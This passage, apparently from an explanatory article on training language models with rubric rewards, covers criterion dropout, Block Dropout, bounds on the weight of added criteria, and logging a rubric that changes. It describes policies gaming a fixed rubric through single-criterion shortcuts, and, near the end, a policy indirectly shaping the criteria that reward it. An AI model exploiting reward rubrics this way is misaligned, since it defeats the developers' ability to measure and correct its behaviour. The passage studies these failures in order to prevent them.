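where dᵢ is the answer's verdict on criterion i minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth 4, the other from four criteria worth 1 each, and almost no other answer in the group meets any of these. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow shortcuts that rely on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement.

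The researchers call this a motivation, not an established mechanism, and there are reasons to doubt it. The formulas describe the lead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also depends on the remaining criteria. The noise also affects shortcuts and essential requirements alike. Correct triage is a single heavy criterion too, and in one step out of four the toddler rubric would rank B above A by 5 points. The researchers mention exempting some criteria from dropout, but they did not test this variant.

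Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If a rubric asks for hydration advice in three wordings and the program drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear in only one step out of eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the advice would go unrewarded in half of the steps. In the main comparison, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, where the earlier pair of runs favored ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

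### What a developer can check when the rubric moves

A policy can train against a fixed rubric for hundreds of steps, and a shortcut that works once will work every time. Revising the rubric can stop the shortcut from working, and new criteria can cover faults that appear only during training. The measured benefits are modest so far, and developers have to weigh them against losing some or all of a fixed rule they could have analyzed.

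Dropout interferes the least with analyzing the rubric before training. The full rubric already exists, so a program can check every selection of criteria that might occur. For the toddler rubric, it would find that an answer with the wrong triage can earn full marks whenever the triage criterion is missing. The developer can then exempt that criterion from dropout.

When a model adds criteria during training, part of the rule doesn't exist yet. Suppose it adds eight criteria worth 2 points each to the toddler rubric. The total weight rises from 10 to 26, and an answer without credit for triage can earn 21/26, or 0.81, where the limit used to be 0.5. Nobody could have calculated that figure without knowing the new weights. But a developer could limit the total weight of added criteria to some number W. If all the added weights are positive, the highest reward without credit for triage is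 then

(5 + W) / (10 + W)

For W = 2, this is 0.58 regardless of the new criteria. If triage gated the whole sum, the limit would stay at 0. These guarantees still depend on the judge's triage verdicts, but not on what the model writes.

Changing criteria also makes the training log harder to interpret. A rise in the average reward from 0.6 to 0.7 could mean that the answers improved or that the new criteria are easier. A developer has to store the exact rubric with the verdicts to trace a reward, and needs a fixed test to measure progress. Rezaei and colleagues used held-out prompts with unchanged human-written rubrics as their fixed test.

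Revising rubrics may also create a new way to exploit the reward. In both online elicitation and DR Tulu, the model that writes new criteria reads the policy's answers and may reward features of them. If it treats a persuasive but useless habit as a strength, it can add a criterion that rewards the habit. The policy would then influence the rubric as well as the judgments made with it, and analyzing the original rubric could not reveal this.
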